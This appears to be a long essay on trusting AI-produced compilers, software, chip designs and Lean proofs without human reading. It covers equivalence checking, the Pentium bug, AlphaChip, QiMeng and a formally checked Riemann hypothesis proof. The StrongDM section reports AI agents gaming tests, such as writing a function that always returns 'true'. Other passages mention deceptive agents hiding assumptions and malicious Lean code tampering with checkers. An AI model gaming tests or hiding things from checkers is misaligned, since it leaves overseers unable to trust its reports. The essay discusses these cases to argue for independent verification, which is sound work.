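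Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because he expected Claude to solve whatever problem the tests set, even if it was the wrong one. He collected existing test suites and had the agents compile well-known open-source programs. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug, so he used GCC as a reference. GCC compiled most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was probably in the files the new compiler had compiled, and the agents could hand some of those back to GCC to narrow it down. They also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

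Finding faults this way didn't require reading the compiler's code, but people did read it. Carlini judged it reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

The finished compiler still had obvious defects. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a program that can run, were somewhat buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. It also relied on GCC for a small step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. It couldn't compile every project, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end of development, new features frequently broke old ones.

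The 99% pass rate is impressive, but it is little evidence against rare mistranslations. GCC's developers had been running their own test suite for years when Csmith found 79 more bugs. Compiling Linux is a demanding test, but a mistranslated instruction does no visible harm until it runs under the wrong conditions. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products for a living, was concerned about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

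A finished compiler is easier to check than a model that does the translating each time. The agents' compiler translates a language with a published definition, and people can freeze one version, run Csmith on it and compare it with GCC. They could also add a translation validator. None of this requires that a human wrote the compiler. For a task that people will repeat many times, it may be safer to have an AI system write a tool that people can test than to have the system do the task itself.

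### Teams that do not read the code

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has gone further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes two rules that McCarthy, the company's co-founder, gives his AI team. People must not write code, and they must not review it. At first the AI agents gamed the tests. For instance, if a test only checked that a function returned "true", they could write a function that always did.

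The team replaced most tests with "scenarios", descriptions of what a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often kept them where the agents writing the code could not see them. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of attempts that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of six outside services, including the login service Okta and the messaging service Slack. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

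This could find many faults that ordinary tests miss. For example, testers could use a copy of a payroll firm's e-mail service to run the program as if it were 29 February and see where it sent the bank details. But they would have to check the outgoing e-mails. If they measured only satisfaction, the program would score well because every employee would have received the correct pay.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that no human reviewed StrongDM's code, wrote the test that validated it or built the copy of the outside service. If the agents misunderstood how Okta treats an expired password, the product and the copy might both contain the mistake, and every scenario would pass. StrongDM could reduce this risk by regularly comparing its copies with the real services. In jmason.ie's *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*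 (2026), a developer calls the approach thought-provoking but says he is not ready for it.

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) defends not reading code more explicitly. Roy argues that people can treat code as a black box if they test it against facts that its author cannot fake. His main example is software for trading on blockchains, which are shared public records of transactions. The tests carry out a trade on a copy of the blockchain and check whether the balances change correctly. Roy has good reason to distrust tests written by the code's author, because in one case 38 of them passed while the feature they were testing did not work at all.

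Roy's system also has AI models from several companies review each change. Over seven weeks, it made more than 1,094 changes to two products, and its checks detected no regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). If the changes were independent and the checks caught every regression, the regression rate would be no more than about one in 365 changes by the 3/n rule. But Roy reports this result himself, and the system that made the changes also checked them for regressions. The result would be more convincing if outsiders had secretly introduced faults and counted how many the checks found.

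*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* takes a more moderate position. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) accept that people can't inspect everything AI agents write, and propose that people instead inspect the evidence for relying on it, including the agent's main decisions, assumptions and uncertainty. They also propose that agents keep monitoring the program after release. A summary of assumptions could be very useful to the payroll firm, since it might reveal that the model had counted overtime by the week. But an agent can't report an assumption it doesn't recognise it has made, and a deceptive agent could leave something out.

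Reading code can also test the process that produced it. A Mechanical Orchard blog post quotes an engineer, Kate Spinney, who would be happy to stop looking at a model's code once she had spent five hours reading its earlier code and found nothing she wanted to remove or greatly change. Suppose she read 1,500 lines, chosen at random. If bad lines occurred independently, the 3/n rule would put their rate at no more than one in 500, so a program of 100,000 lines could still contain 200 of them. The post's author likes Spinney's test but still reads every line.

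## Chips and circuits that no designer can explain

Chip makers stopped reading most of what they manufacture long before AI systems wrote programs. An engineer who wants a circuit that adds two numbers usually writes something like "sum = a + b" in a hardware description language such as Verilog. A synthesis program turns this description into logic gates, the tiny circuits that compute functions such as "and" and "or". Other programs place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, the shapes that the factory will form in silicon and metal. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, so looking at one per second would take about 2,500 years.

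Engineers rely on this software much as programmers rely on compilers, but they check its output more thoroughly, because a factory can't correct a chip after making it. One program works out what circuit the finished shapes form and compares it with the intended gates. Another checks that signals will arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock. Engineers also use equivalence checking, a form of formal verification, to find out whether the gates do what the original description requires.

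### Comparing two circuits

An adder adds binary numbers column by column, as people do in long addition. In each column it adds a digit a, a digit b and the carry c from the column to the right, and passes on a carry of 1 if at least two of the three are 1. An engineer might write this as ab + bc + ca, where ab means "a and b" and the plus sign means "or". A synthesis program might produce ab + c(a xor b) instead, where "a xor b" is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. This can save gates, because the adder needs a xor b anyway to work out the sum. The two formulas look different, but they have only eight possible inputs, so a person can check every case and confirm that they agree.

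| a | b | c | ab + c(a xor b) | ab + bc + ca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas agree on every row, so either circuit can replace the other. An equivalence checker combines the two outputs with xor, which gives 1 only when they differ, and searches for an input that produces a 1. If the synthesis program had left out the last term, producing ab + bc, the search would find a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, where the carry should be 1 but the faulty circuit gives 0.

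There are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years, so the checker has to analyze the circuits instead. Suppose one adder uses the first formula in every column and another uses the second. Both start with no carry. If the carry into a column is the same in both adders, the eight rows show that the carry out is the same too. So the carries agree in all 64 columns, and 64 × 8 = 512 small comparisons cover every pair of numbers.

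Fast adders work out many carries at once, so their columns don't match up as neatly. To compare such circuits, engineers use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver starts from the assumption that the two circuits' outputs differ, works out what else would have to be true, and rules out large groups of inputs whenever it reaches a contradiction. If it rules out every input, the circuits are equivalent. No known method is fast for every formula, and the solver may run out of time, particularly on circuits that multiply, but engineers then know that they have no answer.

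A processor also has registers, small stores of bits that change with each clock tick, so what it does depends on what it did before. If two versions of a processor have corresponding registers that start with the same contents, the checker only has to show that whenever the registers match, they will still match one tick later. They will then match after every tick.

The checker works the same way whether or not a person designed the circuit or anyone understands it. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists adders and counters among the circuits that Nvidia designs with AI, and the company reported in 2022 that its Hopper chips contained nearly 13,000 instances of such circuits. Engineers can compare one of these adders with a plain one and establish that it adds correctly on every input, even if they don't know why the AI system arranged the gates as it did. This is a good counterexample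 to the claim that trust always requires somebody to understand the mechanism.

### The Pentium division error

If the hardware description is wrong, the gates can match it perfectly and still give wrong answers. Intel's early Pentium processors used a version of long division that looked up each digit of the answer, a whole number from −2 to 2, in a table. Five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Later steps could correct a digit that was slightly off, but not a 0 in place of a 2. The faulty processors calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

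Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College, discovered the error in 1994 while doing calculations with prime numbers. *Byte* magazine estimated that it affected one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. At that rate, testers would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated once every 24 days, using different assumptions about the numbers people use and how often they divide. In December 1994 Intel offered to replace the chips, and it took a charge of $475 million.

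Intel and its rival AMD then turned to formal verification for arithmetic. J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used a proof checker to show that the division program in AMD's K5 processor always gave a correctly rounded result. David Russinoff later verified arithmetic circuits in AMD's Athlon. Intel verified the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit, the part that handles numbers with fractions. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had checked the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions mainly by formal verification, and had dropped much of the usual testing there.

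These proofs were possible because an international standard defines the right answer exactly, as the true result rounded to a number the processor can store. The standard doesn't depend on any design, so a designer's mistake can't affect the test. The people who wrote the proofs had to understand the division method very well, but people can use the chips without understanding it.

### How often chips work the first time

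Most new chips still need correcting after manufacture. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips had "first-silicon success", meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure in 2024 was 14.4%, which the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (Verification Academy, 2024) called the lowest in two decades.

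The fall is large, but the survey is fairly small. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people if all 320 answered. In 2024 the organisers also changed how they recruited participants, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. Siemens sells verification software, so it has an interest in showing that verification is hard.

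Logic errors remain a major cause of failure, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing, safety and security. Siemens warns against choosing any one explanation. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail because of how its parts interact in use, even if every block of the chip is correct and every formal check passes. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of the survey's participants use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. The survey doesn't establish whether AI has made failures more or less common.

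The 5% figure means that formal checks and simulation together often miss faults that the physical chip reveals. Engineers usually find these faults by testing the first chips, then correct the design and manufacture it again, so the figure does not mean that 95% of the chips people buy are faulty.

### Machine-made designs with an exact reference

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that score well. One of its changes removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU, a chip for running AI models. A ninth bit in the product of two 4-bit numbers, for example, would be unnecessary. The product can't exceed 15 × 15 = 225, which fits in eight bits, so the ninth would always be 0. Google's engineers confirmed that the changed circuit still gave the right results, and the company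 planned to use it in a future TPU.

This circuit is a weak example of a design beyond human understanding, because AlphaEvolve made the change in the hardware description, where engineers could read it. Google's researchers also noted that the synthesis software had independently found the same saving. The circuit better illustrates why it matters so little who or what designs a digital circuit. The original circuit defined what the new one had to compute, so an equivalence checker could compare them whether a person or a language model had suggested the change.

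Researchers have argued much more about AlphaChip, another Google system. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. It learned by trial and reward to place the blocks to keep wires short and avoid congestion. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older search methods and commercial software generally did better. Google replied that the group had not trained the system on other chips beforehand and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated, and in 2024 published an addendum by Google's researchers describing the method in more detail. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU.

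The critics disputed whether AlphaChip's layouts were better than other methods could produce. Outsiders had trouble settling this because Google did not publish the TPU designs behind its main results. The critics did not claim that the layouts made TPUs calculate wrongly. Moving a block changes how long the wires are and how much power the chip uses, but engineers run the same checks on the finished layout whether a person or software arranged it. People could therefore trust each layout without being justified in trusting the general claim that AlphaChip did better than other methods.

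QiMeng, a Chinese project, uses AI to design whole processors. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes how its software generated one in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. A human team took about 5,000 working hours to design a processor to the same specification. The generated processor could run the Linux operating system and was about as fast as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s. The generated processor had about 4 million gates, over 1,700 times as many as earlier automatically designed circuits, according to *QiMeng* (2025). A second version, from 2025, can work on several instructions at once and is comparable to the Arm Cortex-A53, a design from the 2010s.

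Examples alone can't determine what a circuit should do. Given only seven of the eight rows in the carry table, two different circuits would fit. A processor's table would have far more rows, since even adding two 32-bit numbers involves 2^64 possible pairs. So the software has to guess how the circuit should behave in most cases, and someone has to check those guesses.

The researchers checked the second version mainly by running it. *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (2025) reports that the processor was correct on more than 10^12 instructions from real programs, including Linux and a standard set of speed tests. A processor that executes a billion instructions a second runs that many in about 17 minutes. Even if the instructions were a fair and independent sample of future use, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate at no more than three in 10^12, which at that speed allows an error about every five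 and a half minutes.

The processor may well be far more reliable than that, but better evidence is possible because it follows RISC-V, an instruction set with a published definition. Engineers could use formal verification to check the processor against that definition, or compare it with a human-designed processor they had already verified, without understanding the gates that QiMeng's software chose. Such a check could cover every input of a digital processor, so running programs is a rather weak substitute.

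### A circuit that worked through unintended physics

An equivalence checker treats a circuit as pure logic. Engineers make this assumption hold by designing chips so that each gate settles at 0 or 1 before the next clock tick and neighbouring gates affect one another only through their wires. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, tried designing a circuit without these rules (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

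The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson used a chip whose cells a computer can reconfigure, and allowed the circuit 100 cells and no clock. The task was difficult because each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. His program started with 50 random 1,800-bit strings, each specifying a circuit. It tried every circuit on the real chip, gave the highest scores to those whose output differed most between the two tones, and mixed and altered the best to produce the next 50. After about 4,100 rounds, the output held steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

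To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were needed, but some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Holding the output of one such cell constant still severely impaired the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

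The circuit worked perfectly across the experiment's 10 °C temperature range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, the output for the faster tone became unsteady. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the slower tone became unsteady instead. He also moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%.

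Equivalence checking would have been useless here, because no logical formula described what the cells were doing. Thompson had good evidence that the circuit worked on that part of that chip at the temperatures he tested, but very little evidence that it would work on other chips or in other conditions. He proposed running the search on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that only circuits that worked in all those conditions would score well. People could then have trusted the resulting circuit in a wider range of conditions, even if no one discovered how it worked.

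### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio chips contain metal structures that combine, split and filter signals. Engineers traditionally build these structures from familiar shapes such as spirals and straight lines. In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, in a Princeton-led project, described in *Nature Communications* an AI method that instead fills a grid with patches of metal that look random. *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* (Sullivan, 2025) quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also said the AI sometimes produced faulty designs that people had to correct. The Princeton group has had chips made with this approach and measured them.

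Engineers can validate such a design by simulation and measurement, as they did with a more recent amplifier. In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a grid of 15 by 15 squares, each either metal or empty, which allows about 5 × 10^67 patterns. They simulated 5,000 patterns and trained a neural network to predict the results, because the full simulation was too slow to run on every candidate. A search program then used the network to find a pattern with the electrical properties they wanted. They ran the full simulation on that pattern, built the amplifier and measured it.

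Each of these steps checks the one before. The network might have learned the simulator's behaviour badly, so the researchers compared its prediction with a full simulation. The simulator might have left out something about real materials, so they compared its results with measurements from the hardware. The two agreed well, apart from a slight shift at the highest frequencies. From 1.9 to 2.5 GHz the amplifier produced about 25 watts, and at full output between 51% and 63% of the power it drew became signal.

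Users need an amplifier to perform well enough over a stated range of conditions. No standard defines a single correct output for it, as one does for division. But measurement can establish more about a pattern of metal than testing can about most programs. The metal has no transistors or memory, and its response to a complicated signal follows from its response to each frequency in the signal. That response usually changes smoothly with frequency, so measurements at closely spaced frequencies are good evidence about the response at frequencies in between.

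For the same reason, hidden misbehaviour is much less of a worry. A passive piece of metal can't behave differently on a particular date or during a test, whereas a processor could. A hidden circuit that responded only to a rare sequence of instructions might easily go undetected in a test of 10^12 ordinary ones. The argument that oversight requires understanding is therefore much weaker for a metal pattern than for a processor that nobody has formally verified.

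The complete amplifier is harder to validate than the metal inside it because it contains transistors, whose response depends on the strength of the signal. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured it at different power levels and with a realistic radio signal. They report on one prototype and give no results for extreme temperatures or ageing. A manufacturer would need to test its performance under these conditions before mass-producing it, as Thompson's experience with a warm light bulb suggests.

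At the University of Southern California, Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi design chips with a search algorithm that doesn't use a neural network. Gruet (2026) explains in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* that the algorithm starts with a shape people recognise, such as a spiral, and adds or removes one small piece of metal at a time. It simulates the circuit after each change and undoes the change if performance hasn't improved. The designs can use up to seven layers of metal, and a commercial factory has manufactured some of them. Some of the amplifiers are over 30% efficient at the very high frequencies used in car radar.

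Chenna says they have no explanation for why these shapes work, and Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says he can't explain why they are better than his own. Both understand the physics, which the simulator calculates for any pattern they give it. They can also find out what removing a piece of metal would do by running the simulation again without it. But they can't work out the effect by reasoning about the design, because they don't understand how its pieces produce the result. Using the chips is justified because the simulations agree with the hardware.

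### Can anyone learn to read them?

Sengupta's remark that humans cannot understand the Princeton designs may have been too pessimistic. In November 2026, he and Jonathan Zhou tested whether a language model could explain such patterns (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026, *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*). They gave Claude Opus 5.5 each pattern as a grid of text characters, without a calculator or simulator, and asked it to predict the pattern's electrical response and describe an equivalent circuit, a set of familiar components that would behave the same way. An engineer can check and reason about such a circuit much more easily than a grid of metal squares.

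The model correctly identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22 patterns. On the eight designs that a search algorithm had produced, its average error in predicting the response was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for guessing the same standard value every time. But it placed features of the response about 16% too low in frequency. It also misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 GHz, so it could give a plausible account of how a pattern worked and still be wrong about its purpose. Most of the error came from choosing the wrong equivalent circuit rather than from bad arithmetic.

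The researchers also gave the model seven designs that had failed to meet their targets. It could change at most 12 squares in each and see the results of five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within their targets. This is useful because, according to Zhou and Sengupta, there is no established method for finding out what has gone wrong in such a design. But the simulator, not the model's explanation, showed which repairs had worked, and an engineer would still have to build and measure a repaired design before using it.

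## Proofs that are checked by machine and read by nobody

Engineers can test a radio chip, but mathematicians can't settle a theorem by testing it. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about infinitely many numbers, and however many people check, the next one might be an exception. Mathematicians therefore want proofs, which they have traditionally trusted because other mathematicians read them and found no mistakes. A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. One of the most popular is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times, and which mathematicians later took up.

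### How Lean checks a proof

In his slides, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, introduces it with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. One way to write the theorem and its proof is:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, n = 2 * m + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) :=
  fun ⟨m, h⟩ => ⟨2 * m * m + 2 * m, by rw [h]; ring⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as a whole number n that equals 2m + 1 for some whole number m. The next line states the theorem that if n is odd, then so is n × n. The last line is the proof.

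Lean treats a proof that n is odd as a package containing a number m and a proof that n = 2m + 1. For 7, m is 3. Proving the theorem requires a rule that turns any such package for n into one for n × n. The last line does this by giving 2m² + 2m as the new number. This works because (2m + 1)² = 4m² + 4m + 1 = 2(2m² + 2m) + 1. For 7, the new number is 24, and 2 × 24 + 1 = 49.

The words "rw" and "ring" are tactics, instructions that make Lean work out the algebra. Lean then writes out the whole argument, including every small step the tactics found, as a proof object. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules and that the steps together prove the statement. If the last line had given 2m² + m as the new number, the proof would have failed, because for n = 3, for example, 2 × 3 + 1 would have had to equal 9.

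It doesn't matter if a tactic has bugs or an AI model guesses at the proof, as long as the kernel rejects every bad proof object. Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue in *Lean* that this design, in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs, suits mathematics done with AI.

People can also leave gaps in a proof. If someone writes "sorry" where a proof should be, Lean gives a warning but still lets them use the theorem. The American Institute of Mathematics states the Riemann hypothesis this way, as an open problem. People can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, even if they are false. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, even indirectly, and "sorry" appears in that list too. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* allows only three standard axioms. Roughly, the first makes two statements equal if each implies the other.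 The second lets people treat related objects as the same object, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

The trusted base of a Lean proof is therefore quite small, and it is the same no matter who or what wrote the proof. The statement and the definitions it uses have to mean what people think they mean. If the first line of the example had 2 * m + 2 instead of 2 * m + 1, the theorem would be about the even numbers from 2 upwards. Their squares are even too, so Lean would accept a slightly altered proof, and the theorem would still be called "odd_square". The axioms also have to be consistent, the kernel has to apply the rules correctly, and the computer has to run the kernel without error.

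### Before the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had already used proof assistants when human checking failed. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, made with his student Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees, who worked on it for years. They reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the journal published it in 2005.

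Hales was not satisfied with 99%. In 2003 he started a project to rewrite the whole proof for proof assistants, and he and his colleagues finished it in August 2014 using two of them, HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking one set of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The formal check gave mathematicians the assurance that the referees couldn't give. They didn't have to believe something nobody understood, because Hales understood his argument and had written a book-length plan of it for his colleagues to follow.

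People who check a proof by machine need to understand less of it than a referee does. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team under Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

In September 2026, AI agents did this work on a much larger scale. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of copies of Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It had 13 million lines of Lean and 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof used 29,500. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a human effort to do the same since 2024, compiled the code himself. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, so they would still have believed the theorem if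 the Lean version had been faulty, but they had no older proof of the Riemann hypothesis to rely on.

### Seventeen million lines

In August 2026 Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although Anthropic reported that it improved a related result along the way. Alpöge began his own work with Claude in earnest on 6 October, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). On 15 November they combined several methods and made the decisive breakthrough. By the next day they had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

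On 20 November Alpöge put a four-page note on his website, with links to 14 compressed archives containing 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading them at a minute per line, eight hours a day without a day off, would take 99 years. He released no paper explaining the proof, and he acknowledged in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. He based his account of those parts on a machine-written summary, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his warning that the account "might make zero sense".

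His note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many news outlets repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later said it was a joke. He conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and thought much of it might be unnecessary. He was probably right, since a team at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines five days after the release.

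Unnecessary material does much less harm in a proof than in a program. Pointless lines in a payroll program might conceal a leak of bank details, but an unnecessary lemma only wastes the checker's time. People use a proof only to establish that a theorem is true, and the theorem is true if the steps are valid. The best reason for reading a program is that it may do something unwanted besides its job. That worry hardly applies to a proof once it has been checked, though it does apply to the files that contain the proof, because Lean files can run code.

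The statement that these 17 million lines prove is very short. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users maintain, gives it as:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis is about complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers because the function is zero at all of them, for reasons mathematicians have long understood. It excludes 1 because the function has no proper value there.

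A person with some university mathematics can read these three lines in a few minutes. They still have to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which takes many more lines. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe building up this part of the library and using it to prove a classic theorem of Dirichlet's about primes. They would probably have noticed a badly wrong definition when they tried to prove known results with it. The definition and the statement were both in Mathlib before Alpöge and Claude began, so neither could have adjusted them to make the problem easier.

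### What the checkers did

On the day of the release, Hindustan Times said that checking the proof could take weeks. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in a joint statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. The organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement, which applies four criteria from a 12 November post on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. The post appeared three days before Alpöge's breakthrough, so nobody can have chosen the criteria to suit his proof.

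The communities first had to make sure that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis and not a different statement with the same name. They wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib. Two independent programs, comparator and a comparison tool in a checker called con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Lean users had recommended such files in the community's archived chat because they give everyone a clear target. The file also let people read three lines of Mathlib instead of searching Alpöge's code for a hidden redefinition.

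The communities next exported the proof from the files Alpöge had released as a plain list of definitions, statements and steps, because compiling a Lean file also runs any code in it. People use such code to add notation and tactics, but a malicious author could use it to tamper with Lean itself, for instance by adding a theorem that the kernel never checked. A checker reads the export as data and runs nothing in it. Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and reproduced the same export.

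Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports his finding that the five main theorems, which include versions of the generalised hypothesis, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The argument contained no "sorry". According to HeadTopics, he also tested whether he could use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test of the statement as well as the proof, because a subtly wrong version of the hypothesis would probably not imply them.

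| Checker | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | accepted all 175,187 files; Sutherland's run on the full export still in progress |
| nanoda, written in Rust | accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | accepted the export, according to the joint statement |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | accepted all 175,187 files |

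With lean4lean, five files at first reached a limit on computing steps, but they passed when Sutherland raised it. The first row of the table contains a small discrepancy. The joint statement of 21 November says the official kernel had already checked the full export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that this run was still under way in Sutherland's log, as updated on 22 November. Someone else may have completed the run, or the joint statement may have been slightly premature. The discrepancy matters little, because the official kernel had already checked each file separately and other checkers had accepted the whole export. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

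These repetitions protect against different mistakes. If a stray electrical fault made one computer accept a bad step, another computer would almost certainly reject it, so it helps that dozens of people ran the same software. But a bug in the kernel would cause the same mistake on all of those computers, and only a differently written checker could reveal it. And if the logic that all the checkers follow were inconsistent, they could all work perfectly and still accept a false theorem.

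### Checkers with proofs of their own

The joint statement responds to the worry about Lean's logic by citing the checkers con-leche and con-ron. Each comes with a machine-checked proof, "relative to set theory", that it accepts no invalid argument. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a long record without known errors, because it covers every argument the checker could be given, including one that an AI system designed to fool it. CompCert's proof was better evidence than its test results for the same reason.

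Lean's logic, however, has been proved consistent only relative to set theory. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, provided a computer could list the axioms. So anyone who wants to prove that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something that Lean's logic cannot prove. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of an earlier version of Lean is consistent if the usual axioms of set theory remain consistent after the addition of some extremely large infinite sets, which the usual axioms can't prove to exist. Most mathematicians would be astonished if that assumption failed, and its failure would raise concerns about more than one proof.

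A person who relies on the two checkers also trusts whatever program checked the proofs about them. If that program was Lean, a flaw in Lean could in principle have let through a false proof that con-leche is sound. For a bad step in the Riemann proof to be accepted as a result, con-leche would need a bug that happened to accept that step, and the flaw in Lean would have to have let that bug pass. This is possible but very unlikely. A proof about a checker covers its source code, but the program that runs is a compiled version, so the compiler and the processor must also be trusted.

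None of this applies to proofs that nobody has formalised. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics" that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A reader of a formalised result only has to check the statement, because the kernel checks the proof. Without a formal proof, the reader has to check every step. Suppose 300 of the manuscripts had no formal proof and 95% of those were correct. Fifteen would be wrong, and someone would have to read all 300 to find them. The success of the formalised results would be some evidence for the others only if the model was equally good at both, and it may have formalised the easier ones.

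### Is one program vouching for another?

An AI model wrote most of the proof, and other programs marked it correct. Hindustan Times concedes that this "sounds worryingly circular", but says that AI models and proof checkers are very different kinds of software. An AI model produces its answers statistically and may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, while a proof checker applies fixed rules literally.

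That difference helps, but the check isn't circular mainly because people's reasons for trusting the kernel don't depend on Claude. People wrote the kernel years before the proof existed, experts have read its code, and mathematicians have used it on a large library of theorems they already knew to be true. It would be circular to trust the proof because of the checker and the checker because of the proof. The objection would be stronger if a single AI model had written the proof and all the checkers, since they might then share the model's mistakes.

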